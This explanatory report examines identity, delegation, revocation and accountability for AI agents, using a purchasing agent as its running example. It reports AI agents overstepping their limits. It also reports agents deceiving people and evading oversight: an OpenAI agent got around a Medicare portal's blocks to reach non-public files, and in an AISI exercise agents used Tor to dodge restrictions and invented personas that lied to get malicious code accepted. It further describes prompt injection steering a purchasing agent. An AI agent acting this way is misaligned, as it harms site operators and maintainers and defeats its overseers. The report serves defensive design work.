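Blackburn and colleagues work for ChainIT, which sells identity and payment software. Their paper describes the company's design for controlling payments but reports no tests of it. Its most useful idea for firm A is to reserve money before an agent may spend it. In their example, an agent has $5,000 left in its monthly budget when two payments of $4,000 arrive at the same moment. The system handles them one at a time, reserving the money for the first and refusing the second.

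The design also ties each permission to one exact payment. Software calculates a digest of the payer, the recipient, the destination account, the amount and other details. The approval, the reservation and a single-use payment credential all refer to this digest. The payment system recalculates the digest before sending the money. If a fraudster has changed the destination account since the approval, the digests differ and the system stops the payment.

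The agent in the example may pay approved cloud service suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. It pays a routine $3,800 invoice without a person's approval. When it proposes to pay $50,000 to a new supplier, the finance director and a second person must both approve that exact payment. Their approval doesn't raise the agent's limits for later payments.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) also ties permission to a particular transaction. The user's authorisation is a signed mandate, which a digest links to the transaction's contents, so a mandate for 2,000 hinges at €4,600 would not cover an order for 20,000. This link alone doesn't limit the mandate to one use. Blackburn and colleagues cite work by Lan and others that adds a single-use rule to AP2 to prevent reuse when several requests arrive together.

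Exact approval protects the manager better than a general spending limit, but it removes much of the benefit of having an agent. It also doesn't protect against a false invoice because, as Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge, a person with full authority may approve exactly the payment that a fraudster wants.

### How quickly a withdrawn permission stops working

Suppose the manager cancels the purchase at 10:00. Supplier B won't know this from the token, because the signatures and codes remain valid. The time until the cancellation takes effect depends on how supplier B checks the token's status:

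| Supplier B's check | Longest delay | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry time only, with one-hour tokens | One hour | Nobody can stop a token sooner |
| Saved list of cancelled tokens, at most 15 minutes old | 15 minutes | Supplier B must keep fetching new lists |
| Live check before every order | Almost none | Orders wait if the status service is down |

Prakash chose the first method. Tokens in the Agent Identity Protocol should last less than an hour, and the current version has no working way to cancel them earlier. Supplier B can therefore check a token without contacting firm A's systems each time, but an hour is long enough to place many orders.

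Blackburn and colleagues combine the other two methods. A saved list is acceptable only if

current time − time of issue ≤ min(limit for this level of risk, limit in the company's policy)

If the limits are 60 and 15 minutes, a list issued at 10:00 is valid until 10:15, so a cancellation at 10:01 might go unnoticed for 14 minutes. The design requires a live check for a new recipient, a changed destination or a large amount. This compromise is sensible because a few seconds' delay matters little for a large order, while a wrong delivery could cost thousands of euros. If supplier B can't get a current answer, it should hold or refuse the order rather than assume that the old permission still applies.

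A chain of agents can lengthen this delay. Suppose each company exchanges the previous token for its own one-hour token without checking whether the original permission still exists. An agent could exchange its token just before it expires, and the next agent could do the same. With a chain of *n* tokens, a cancelled permission could last for almost *n* hours. Attenuated tokens avoid this because every later token keeps the first token's expiry time.

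They also make it easier to cancel part of a chain. Supplier B recalculates every code along the way, so it can put *s*₂ on its list of cancelled codes. This blocks the logistics company's agent and any agent it has passed the token to, but the purchasing agent can continue.

Long tasks need access that lasts. Tabata notes that agents may continue to work long after the user has left, and that refresh tokens, which a client exchanges for new access tokens, are important for this. To stop such an agent, the authorisation server must also cancel the refresh token. Enterprise-managed authorisation has a similar gap, because firm A's administrator can immediately stop the identity provider from issuing new statements, but supplier B's existing access token may still work until it expires.

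### What a deceived agent can still do

A limited token doesn't prevent prompt injection. If a carrier's remark leads the purchasing agent to order €5,000 worth of hinges for a stranger's warehouse, the order is within the limit and supplier B accepts it. Prakash states that the Agent Identity Protocol doesn't address harmful use of permissions an agent really has, and Dissanayaka makes the same point about OAuth.

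The token still limits the loss. If supplier B keeps a running total, the agent can't spend more than €5,000. It also can't use the token at another supplier or after the day ends. With the manager's password, it could have ordered as much as firm A's credit allowed. If the hostile text had reached only the logistics company's agent, the loss would have been at most €800.

A more precise restriction can prevent this attack. If the manager's permission covers only deliveries to firm A's factory, supplier B refuses an order to any other address, even if the agent has been tricked into placing it. Ibrahim and Li argue for fixed limits of this kind because instructions to the model can't reliably prevent prompt injection once an agent has powerful tools. But someone has to think of each restriction in advance, and each one may block a legitimate order.

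The restrictions have to come from the manager or firm A's software, because a deceived purchasing agent could give an attacker's agent its full authority rather than just €800 of it. The Agent Identity Protocol can limit the number of delegations, and ChainIT's design can forbid them. Under either rule, the deceived agent could still place the orders itself on the attacker's instructions.

A deceived agent may also ask for more authority. If it requests a new scope, the manager sees a normal consent page and may assume the task needs that scope. Dissanayaka wants software around the agent to check whether such a request fits what the user asked for, which OAuth doesn't do.

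Spending limits also don't stop a deceived agent from passing supplier B's prices to the shipping-quote server, because the agent doesn't need supplier B's token to send them. Firm A could limit the token to the price of one type of hinge, so that the agent never receives the full price list.

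## Finding out which agents exist and tracing what they did

Supplier B can check the key and token of any agent that presents them. It may also want to know which agents exist, so that it can recognise an unfamiliar caller or find out who was behind a suspicious order. A public directory of agents sounds like the obvious solution, but it can be asked to support three quite different claims:

- **This agent is listed.** Anyone can confirm this by looking it up.
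- **This caller is the listed agent.** The directory must also contain a public key, and the caller must prove that it holds the matching private key.
- **No unlisted agents are acting.** Somebody would have to watch every route by which an agent can act, and tell agents from people on each of them.

An agent doesn't need a directory entry to send a request, so a directory can't rule out that unlisted agents are acting. Searching the internet can miss agents too. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 30,000 copies of the agent program OpenClaw exposed to the internet, but this kind of search finds only programs that accept incoming connections. It would miss firm A's purchasing agent if that agent only sends requests.

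### How a listing works

Suppose the logistics company wants customers to find its delivery agent. A typical directory would handle the listing like this:

1. The company registers the agent's name, address, skills and public key.
2. The directory checks that the company controls the web domain in the name and holds the private key. It can ask the company to publish a code on its website and sign a random number.
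3. Firm A's purchasing agent searches the directory for a delivery agent and receives the entry.
4. The purchasing agent contacts the listed address and asks the delivery agent to sign a new random number. If the signature matches the listed key, firm A has reached the listed agent.
5. The company renews the entry regularly. If it stops, the directory marks the entry as expired.
6. If the company withdraws the agent or loses its key, the directory changes the entry's status so that nobody relies on it.

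Supplier B can make the same check in reverse when the delivery agent calls. Renewal matters because entries can easily remain after what they describe is gone, as with the many short-lived tool servers in the MCP registry. But removing an entry doesn't stop the agent, and other companies may keep using a saved copy of it. The directory should also keep a record of old entries, because supplier B may need to know months later who held a key on the day of a disputed order.

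### Names, searches and contact rules

Several designs build on the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.com into network addresses. In *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, Huang, Narajala and Habler (2025) propose a directory that would cover agents using different protocols, with formal registration and renewal. According to *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025), an agent's name in ANS states its capability, organisation and version, among other things. A registration authority checks the agent's identity and capabilities, and a certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties them to the agent's public key.

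Like a signed agent card, such a certificate is only as reliable as the tests behind it. Putting the version in the name helps customers notice when a new release makes those tests out of date.

*Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents* (2026) compares ANS with DNS-AID, another design based on DNS. DNS-AID requires signed DNS records and publishes in DNS how to verify the agent's server, so an impostor's server would fail the check. ANS spreads its information over several DNS records and other files, which the searching agent must combine. According to the paper, such designs differ in how many lookups they need and how much they depend on outside services. Each extra lookup adds delay and can fail.

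*The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025) describes a directory run by AGNTCY, a project that builds shared infrastructure for agents. The directory stores signed records that users can search by capability instead of by name. Each record's identifier is derived from its contents, so a firm can store the identifier to refer to one exact version of an agent's description.

A public address also lets strangers send an agent hostile text. To counter this, the SAGA design lets users set rules about who may contact their agents. Zhou and Zhang explain that SAGA separates permission to make contact from authorisation of the requests that follow. For example, Firm A could let the delivery agent ask when the factory is open but still refuse its request to change an order.

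InterSAGE has the most ambitious identity record. Each agent carries a card that names its developer, code package, operator and the setting it runs in, with a separate signature for each. An intruder who took over the logistics company's systems could not pass off different code as the original developer's. Zou and colleagues also require an agent to present credentials for its skills and tools, issued by their distributors.

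### Which designs are in use

InterSAGE is only a design so far. Zou and colleagues call their work a positioning paper and leave security proofs, performance tests and experience from real deployments to later publications. They compare InterSAGE's features with those of more than 50 related efforts, but they don't measure how well any of them withstands an attack. Their earlier design, BlockA2A, used a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers. They abandoned that approach because of delays, transaction fees and the need for everyone to share the ledger.

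The AGNTCY paper describes an implementation that reuses the registries in which companies already store packaged software, which gives it a more practical starting point than InterSAGE. The paper calls the directory scalable, but that claim needs tests with many agents and with hostile registrations. Huang and colleagues present ANS as an architecture with defined procedures for registration and lookup. This specification still needs testing and isn't evidence that ANS works at scale.

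The official MCP registry is in everyday use, but it lists tool servers, so it doesn't help supplier B recognise a calling agent. Products on the market offer few other ways to do this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 deployed agents and found that only six, all platforms for businesses, supported A2A, the protocol that uses agent cards.

### What operators disclose

The Index also found that seven of the 30 agents published a stable program name and their IP address ranges, so that a website could recognise them by comparing the two. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. For 21 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI. Platforms for businesses generally left this disclosure to their customers.

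These figures describe what companies document, so agents may identify themselves more often than the figures suggest. But website owners will find it hard to rely on undocumented signals. The Index dates from February 2026, and some products may have changed since.

Agents also differ in whether they respect websites' limits on automated visitors. Many sites use a file called `robots.txt` to ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. The makers of six of the 30 agents explicitly stated that their crawlers respect it. The makers of 16 made no clear statement about this file, tests meant to exclude automated visitors, or how the agent reaches websites. The makers of one agent, BrowserUse, advertised its ability to get past such tests and browse "like a human". A directory entry would not reveal an agent designed to look like a person.

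### Inventories inside one company

Firm A can get much closer to a complete list of its own agents, because it controls its network and passwords. It gives each agent an entry with a responsible employee, a purpose, a key and a list of permitted tools. Its gateway refuses any agent without an entry, and its firewall blocks connections that bypass the gateway. An unlisted agent may still exist on the network, but it can't reach the firm's tools.

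This works only if every protected action passes through a checkpoint, which security engineers call complete mediation. Zhou and Zhang point out that agents make this difficult because one action can have effects in tools, other agents and outside services. An agent given part of a task may also keep working on it after the agent that delegated it has changed its plan. Once the purchasing agent hands the delivery to the logistics company, later actions no longer pass through firm A's gateway.

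The purchasing manager could also run a private agent at home and give it the password for supplier B's website, in which case none of its activity would pass through firm A's gateway. Firm A could look for such agents by comparing its inventory of agents with supplier B's records of orders and logins. It could stop most of them from placing orders by asking supplier B to accept orders only from listed keys.

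Nobody controls all the entry points on the open internet. Supplier B can set rules for its own server, and GitHub can set rules for its own site, but neither can make an agent register before it visits someone else's server or site.

### What a log has to connect

Suppose supplier B receives an order for 20,000 hinges and later asks who was responsible. B's log should contain the signed request, the token and the time. Firm A's log should connect the signing key to one run of the agent, the manager's instructions and the text the agent had read. Only the two logs together could show that a genuine agent placed the order after reading a hostile remark from a carrier.

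InterSAGE would make such logs hard to falsify. Each record contains a digest of the one before it, and a protected part of the agent's system signs the records. Changing an old record would break the chain from that point on. But if firm A controlled the signing key and nobody else held a copy of the log, firm A could write a new chain from the beginning. Supplier B would be better protected if firm A regularly sent it the latest digest. Actions taken outside the protected system would not appear in the log.

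### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, tried a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance programme Medicare. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal refused some of the agent's requests and that the agent got around the blocks. It opened non-public files, including internal program files and settings. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

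Documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises, show how slowly the news travelled:

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for public security tips | 83 |
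| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |

If the agent's requests had carried OpenAI's signature, Services Australia could have traced them to the company in June, but only if it had noticed them. The agency learned of the breach only from the email, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without it (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will also examine why its systems missed the access.

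OpenAI already knew whose agent it was, so better identification would not have shortened the four weeks between its internal record and its email either. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it should have told those affected much sooner. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes OpenAI as saying that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Australia is considering mandatory reports, which would address this delay more directly than a directory could.

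A signature would not have fixed the vulnerability in the portal either. The agent needed no account or password to exploit it, so a person could have done the same. Services Australia could have refused automated visitors without a valid signature, but it would have needed a reliable way to distinguish automated visitors from the researchers and academics who use the portal. Kwon advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. That advice suits the company whose agent broke in, but repairing the vulnerability would have stopped both identified and unidentified intruders.

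The case also shows that reconstructing events from an operator's logs can be expensive. OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 dedicated processors, which cost more than $500,000 a day. It had informed over 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. If its logs had linked each outgoing request to an agent and a destination from the start, it could probably have found the affected organisations sooner.

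Outsiders have to rely on weaker evidence. Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* (2026) reports that the research organisation Transluce found three other cases of agents probing websites for vulnerabilities in May and June. Transluce saw no evidence of a successful break-in and could link only two cases to agents attributed to OpenAI. One of the two involved the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and Australia's deputy prime minister had called the agent's activity there "entirely normal". The agent retrieved only a public file, but it took the file from a test server after the main site had blocked the download. In a log that recorded only successful downloads, this would look like an ordinary visit.

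Researchers traced edits on a German wiki to OpenAI through account names, cloud addresses and visits from the company's IP addresses (eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*). Volunteers later found more sites with agent activity (Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026)).

### False contributors on GitHub

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a complete inventory of the agents it was testing, but it took up to three days to notice what one of them was doing. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

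In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student, noticed the code and posted a warning. One of the agent's accounts insisted the code was harmless, and another, posing as an engineer in Germany, agreed. Demir told Reuters that he had thought the agent was human "because it was clearly lying to me" (Carrier Management (2026)). The maintainer rejected the code, and GitHub later suspended the false accounts.

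AISI noticed the activity on 28 July because data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The test conditions were unusual because AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so the case doesn't show how often agents behave like this elsewhere.

If AISI's network had signed everything its agents sent, GitHub could have seen that the supposed engineer and the author of the code came from the same network, and the maintainer would have known that the second opinion wasn't independent. But the agent used Tor to avoid some of GitHub's network restrictions, and any traffic that bypassed AISI's signing system would have had no signature. To prevent this, AISI would have had to block every other route out of its network.

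The accounts were poor evidence of which agent was acting. One agent used several accounts and left instructions that led later agents to reuse them. GitHub could suspend an account without knowing how many agents had used it, but AISI needed its own records to work out what each run had done.

Requiring agents to declare themselves would have stopped this agent only if GitHub could also detect an agent that claimed to be human. The people involved protected themselves by checking what the code did, which works no matter who sent the code. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being careful.

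### How services treat callers without identification

Identification works on agents that present it. Its force therefore depends on how each service treats the ones that don't, and that will differ from one service to another:

| Service | A possible rule for callers without valid identification | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier B's ordering server | Refuse all orders | A thief steals a key, or a listed agent follows hostile text |
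| A public statistics portal | Allow published tables, with a limit on requests | A caller uses a vulnerability in the public pages |
| A code-sharing site | Allow reading, and review proposed changes more strictly | An agent builds up a convincing human identity |

Supplier B can use the strictest rule because it knows its customers and can ask them to register their agents' keys. A public website that refused unsigned requests would turn away most people, whose browsers don't sign requests, and nearly every agent in the Index. If it refused only visitors that identify themselves as agents, it would penalise operators who disclose their agents and give the others a reason to disguise theirs as people.

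Websites could instead give agents a reason to identify themselves. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* suggests using `robots.txt` to direct agents to a separate part of a site, where they could present credentials and use a service designed for them. `robots.txt` isn't binding, so an agent could ignore the suggestion. Supplier B could encourage agents to follow it by offering current stock figures and faster orders there, and by limiting how many pages an unidentified visitor can open. Operators who hid their agents would then be at a disadvantage, even if supplier B never detected the agents.

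## Who should issue agent identities, and the objections

Supplier B must trust whoever issued an agent's identity before it can reward the agent for identifying itself. The issuer decides which agents qualify and may later withdraw an identity, so it has some power over who can trade through an agent.

### Five possible issuers

A firm can issue its own agent's identity by publishing a key on its website. A large platform or payment network can also issue identities, as Visa does for shopping agents. Certificate authorities, which check who controls a web domain and sign a certificate for it, could offer the same service for agents. A government could run a public register of agents.

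The fifth option is a decentralised identifier (DID), which the holder creates and controls with a secret key. A DID doesn't show who the holder is, so other organisations issue verifiable credentials, which are signed statements such as "this key belongs to firm A".

Suppose an impostor obtains an identity in firm A's name and supplier B ships 2,000 hinges to the wrong warehouse. Contracts and national laws differ, but the loss would probably fall like this:

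| Issuer | Who can refuse or withdraw the identity | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Firm A, for its own agents | Supplier B if it trusted a lookalike website, firm A if it lost its own key |
| A platform or payment network | The platform or network | Whoever its rules name, such as the seller or a bank |
| A certificate authority | The authority, or software makers that stop trusting it | Supplier B, unless the authority accepts liability |
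| A government | The responsible agency, perhaps subject to appeal | Supplier B, unless the law provides compensation |
| The holder, through a DID | Often nobody for the identifier, but issuers can withdraw their credentials | Supplier B, which may not know whom to sue |

Payment networks have an advantage here because they already have rules for disputed purchases. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports on a discussion of this at a FIDO Alliance conference. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer, said that credit card regulations currently provide the legal protection when an agent makes a fraudulent online purchase. Frances Zelazny of the identity company Prove replied that cards are only weakly tied to a person's identity. Card rules also wouldn't help supplier B if firm A ordered on account and paid by invoice.

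The case for a public register is that it would show whom to hold responsible for an agent. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose an independent register that ties each agent to an identified person or company. They argue that technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They acknowledge that participants outside the system limit their design, which still needs testing.

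SpruceID, a digital identity company, favours DIDs and verifiable credentials. It wants a demonstration that compares them with ordinary OAuth delegation on security, scalability and how much work each takes to run. That would help supplier B more than another argument about which design is better in principle.

### NIST's concept paper and ten tenets

In February 2026, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds example security systems from commercial products, asked for advice in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It asked what information an agent's identity should contain, whether that identity should last for one task or stay fixed, and how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can predict everything it will do.

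The paper proposed testing existing standards, including MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE. It focused on agents inside companies and left untrusted outside agents for possible later work. That work would help a company control its own agent, but it wouldn't help a supplier decide whether to accept an unfamiliar one.

The paper drew more than 600 responses. NIST's Ryan Galluzzo said most of them came with dozens of pages of attachments, and that the centre decided early to cover consumer agents as well. More respondents wanted to extend existing standards than to start afresh. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* reports that in September the centre outlined a demonstration for agents in software development.

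NIST published ten tenets on 27 October 2026, in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them by purpose rather than one by one:

- Each agent has its own identity, separate from the people and systems it works for. The identity leads back to whoever launched the agent.
- The agent's access is minimal, temporary and revocable. It can order hinges this week, and firm A can stop it sooner.
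- A person becomes involved when the stakes rise, for instance before a large order to a new address.
- What the agent may do is separate from what it decides to try. The model may choose to order 20,000 hinges, but it can't change the spending limit.
- The system records the agent's actions in a log that the agent can't alter and that reveals any tampering.

According to Biometric Update, stopping a confused deputy attack requires combining delegation, minimal access, separate policies and deterministic access decisions, meaning that the same request under the same rules always gets the same answer. For example, a limit on delivery addresses works only if the manager includes it in the delegation and ordinary software, rather than the model, enforces it.

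NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. The centre plans further demonstrations and a practice guide with working examples. Its recent documents use "super intelligence" for AI because an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to do so.

### What the standards groups want

In *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), the AI identity group of the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, calls separate identities for agents its most important recommendation. Its members report that private equity firms let AI assistants log in with partners' credentials to examine possible acquisitions, and that insurers' agents decide claims while logged in as human staff. These reports don't show how often agents use people's logins, but they show that the practice has spread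 to work where a company may need to prove who made a decision.

The group also reports agents using tokens that last four months, and recommends that most tokens expire within minutes. But it thinks many of the risks come from weak ways of deciding whom to trust, not from the token format. Companies often exchange keys by hand and keep their own lists of permitted agents, which becomes impractical as they add partners.

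It suggests OpenID Federation, a standard for sharing trust decisions. Suppose a furniture trade association checks firm A and signs a statement about its identity service. If supplier B trusts the association, its software can follow the signatures from the association to firm A and then to the agent. The association is the trust anchor, the organisation where the chain starts. Supplier B must still choose its trust anchors, but it doesn't have to check every customer itself.

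*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, proposes keeping companies' existing identity systems as the authority and extending them to agents. It says a supplier can either register an outside agent in advance, which gives strong guarantees but takes effort, or check signed, time-limited credentials with each request. The coalition recommends strict defaults for unfamiliar agents, such as read-only access.

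*The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) explains that MCP authorisation currently assumes a person who approves access in a browser. That doesn't suit an agent that runs in the cloud while its user is away, or one that passes limited authority to another agent. The MCP maintainers' August plan is to finish support for DPoP, which makes stolen tokens harder to use, and to define a standard path for agent identity and delegation using workload identity. The plan doesn't name an issuer, so supplier B would still have to decide whose identities to accept.

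### What the law requires

Guidance on agent identity is largely voluntary. On 1 May 2026 six cyber agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which calls for verified agent identities. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* notes that neither this guidance nor NIST's project is binding on most development teams.

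The EU's AI Act imposes a narrower duty. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This protects someone who chats with an agent, but it doesn't require the agent to identify itself or whoever it represents to supplier B's ordering server.

A company can be responsible for what its AI does even without a special identity law. Blycha and colleagues cite a Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. But that customer knew which company ran the chatbot. Supplier B may not know who sent an unidentified agent, so a right to compensation could be worth little.

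Existing law on delegation also fits AI agents imperfectly, because legislators and courts developed it for human representatives such as estate agents. Help Net Security's *In 2027, "the agent did it" stops being an excuse* (2026) reports that SailPoint expects a mandatory US standard for autonomous agents. SailPoint sells identity security and would benefit from such a standard.

### Tracking people through their agents

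An agent that uses the same identity everywhere makes its user easy to track. A person's agent might order medicine, look for a debt adviser and join a political party. If the services compared records, they could link the three errands, and the delivery address for the medicine could reveal the person's name. The issuer could learn even more if services asked it to confirm the identity before every transaction.

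How long an identity lasts affects this risk. The Coalition for Secure AI proposes short-lived identities in its summary, but in its detailed recommendations it calls for one that lasts for the agent's whole life. A company might reasonably want a persistent record of its own agents, but it could still give them different, short-lived identifiers to use with outside services.

Selective disclosure goes further, because it lets an agent prove one fact from a credential without revealing the others. One format for this, SD-JWT, is among the standards SpruceID wants to adapt for agents. Suppose firm A wants to prove that its agent may spend €5,000 without giving supplier B the purchasing manager's name:

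1. Firm A's identity service writes down four facts: the company, the manager's name, the spending limit and the delivery address. It adds a different random value to each and calculates a digest of each pair.
2. The service signs a credential containing the four digests and the agent's public key, but not the facts themselves.
3. The agent sends supplier B the credential with three of the facts and their random values. It leaves out the manager's name.
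4. Supplier B calculates the three digests again and checks that they match those in the credential. The agent also signs a new random number to prove that it holds the right key.

The credential still contains the digest of the manager's name, but supplier B can't work out the name from it. If the digest had been made without the random value, supplier B could calculate digests for a list of firm A's employees and see which one matched.

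This hides the name but doesn't by itself prevent tracking. The digests, the signature and the agent's key are the same each time the agent uses the credential, so two suppliers could recognise the same agent. Firm A could instead issue a batch of single-use credentials, each with new random values and a new key. Suppliers might still connect the orders by the delivery address, which no form of selective disclosure can hide if the supplier needs it.

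Firm A's signature reveals only the company, but a credential that a private user signed alone would identify that user. To avoid this, a bank or another organisation with many customers would have to sign for private users. It could keep a record linking each user's name to their agent and release the name only in a fraud investigation. Victims would then have a way to find the person responsible, but users would have to trust the organisation with that record.

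### Gatekeepers and small developers

If most shops accept identities from only two or three companies, those companies can decide which agents may do business. They could charge high fees, favour their own agents or withdraw a competitor's identity. A developer that lost its identity would lose access to thousands of shops at once, perhaps without a clear explanation or a chance to appeal.

Supporters of common identities can reply that agents already depend on other companies' decisions. Supplier B can block an agent's network address without giving a reason, and honest agents may be blocked because of how others on the same network behave. A recognised identity would let supplier B block one agent instead of everyone who uses the same cloud company. It could also help a little-known developer prove that its agent isn't an impostor.

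The reply is strongest when shops accept several independent issuers. An open standard lets new issuers apply for acceptance, but it can't make shops trust them. The OpenID Foundation's group expects large organisations to run their own trust anchors and smaller ones to rely on anchors run by others. This is cheaper for a small company but makes it dependent on somebody else's rules. The group wants systems to refuse access whenever they can't verify the chain of trust. That prevents attackers from exploiting a weak fallback, but it would also shut out honest developers outside the accepted federations.

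Small developers would also have to protect and replace keys, keep logs and respond to stolen credentials. SailPoint expects large companies to start refusing outside agents that lack cryptographic proof of their identity, ownership and permitted access. It found that 79% of enterprises have deployed agents, but only 2% have identity controls designed for them. It also reports that 24% govern agent security, so the size of the gap depends on what counts as a control. Even if the true share is well above 2%, a sudden requirement could exclude many working agents.

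Matching the requirements to the risk would reduce this burden. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends only basic controls, such as registration and short-lived credentials, for an agent that answers common questions from public information. It reserves the full set, including human approval and continuous checks, for work such as handling money. A student would not have to buy special hardware to publish an agent that compares hinge prices. The cost would rise if the student later wanted the agent to place orders, and a new company offering that kind of agent would have to compete with firms that have already paid that cost.

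### False confidence in identified agents

A "verified agent" label could lead supplier B's staff to approve an order they would otherwise have questioned, even though a carrier's hostile remark could have misled the genuine agent. The six cyber agencies warn that an agent acting under a trusted identity can produce "audit logs that appear legitimate and delay detection".

The label may also become outdated. The Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group, first tried to extend its list of human identity risks to agents, but found that agents needed a separate list. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes identities that outlast their agents, and "identity drift", in which an agent gains new abilities while its level of trust stays the same. Firm A's agent might have started by comparing prices and later gained the power to pay invoices.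 If supplier B never reviewed the agent's record, it could still be trusting the agent based on its earlier, much less dangerous job.

Valid credentials can also be stolen. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents found working credentials and shared access information with each other. John Fiske, who leads Kantara's work on these risks, gave the attack as an example of agents posing as people. But for supplier B, it more clearly illustrates the risk of stolen access, because the agents would have passed a check that tested only whether the credentials were valid.

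Agent identities can be useful even if they don't guarantee that an agent is safe. An identity lets a firm withdraw one agent's access without stopping the others, and it gives investigators a starting point. But one reader of NIST's August post fairly objects that permissions limit what an agent can reach, not what it does there. Another points out that an agent's permissions may all still be valid after its task has drifted from what the user wanted.

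Supplier B should therefore keep its limits on amounts and delivery addresses for every agent. It could also replace the label "verified agent" with a more precise one, such as "this key belongs to firm A", so that staff are less likely to mistake an identity check for a check of the order.

Human approval isn't a complete answer either, because of consent fatigue. NIST compares it to the effect of an attack in which criminals send so many login prompts that the victim eventually accepts one.

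### Where evidence could settle the disagreements

Some of these choices depend on values. A person who fears surveillance may accept more fraud in return for anonymous agents, while a supplier that has lost goods may want a name attached to every order. People also disagree about whether private companies or governments should have the power to exclude an agent. Data can show the drawbacks of each choice, but people still have to decide how much privacy is worth.

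Deciding who pays is partly a value judgement too, and the decision affects who gets an identity. If issuers had to compensate supplier B for every mistake, they would check applicants more carefully, but they would also have a reason to reject small or unusual developers whose agents were hard to assess. If supplier B had to bear every loss, issuers could admit more developers but would have less reason to investigate them.

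Other disagreements are about facts and could be tested. A group of suppliers could require signed identities for some types of order, then compare fraud losses and wrongly refused orders with those for similar orders under the old rules. Researchers could give shops selectively disclosed credentials and measure how often the shops can still link purchases by the same person. Researchers could also test whether a "verified agent" label creates false confidence by showing staff identical suspicious orders with and without the label.

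NIST's planned demonstrations could provide some of this evidence if they include hostile agents and companies with no existing relationship. A successful login between cooperating systems would show that the standards work together, but not whether supplier B loses fewer hinges or how many honest buyers it turns away.
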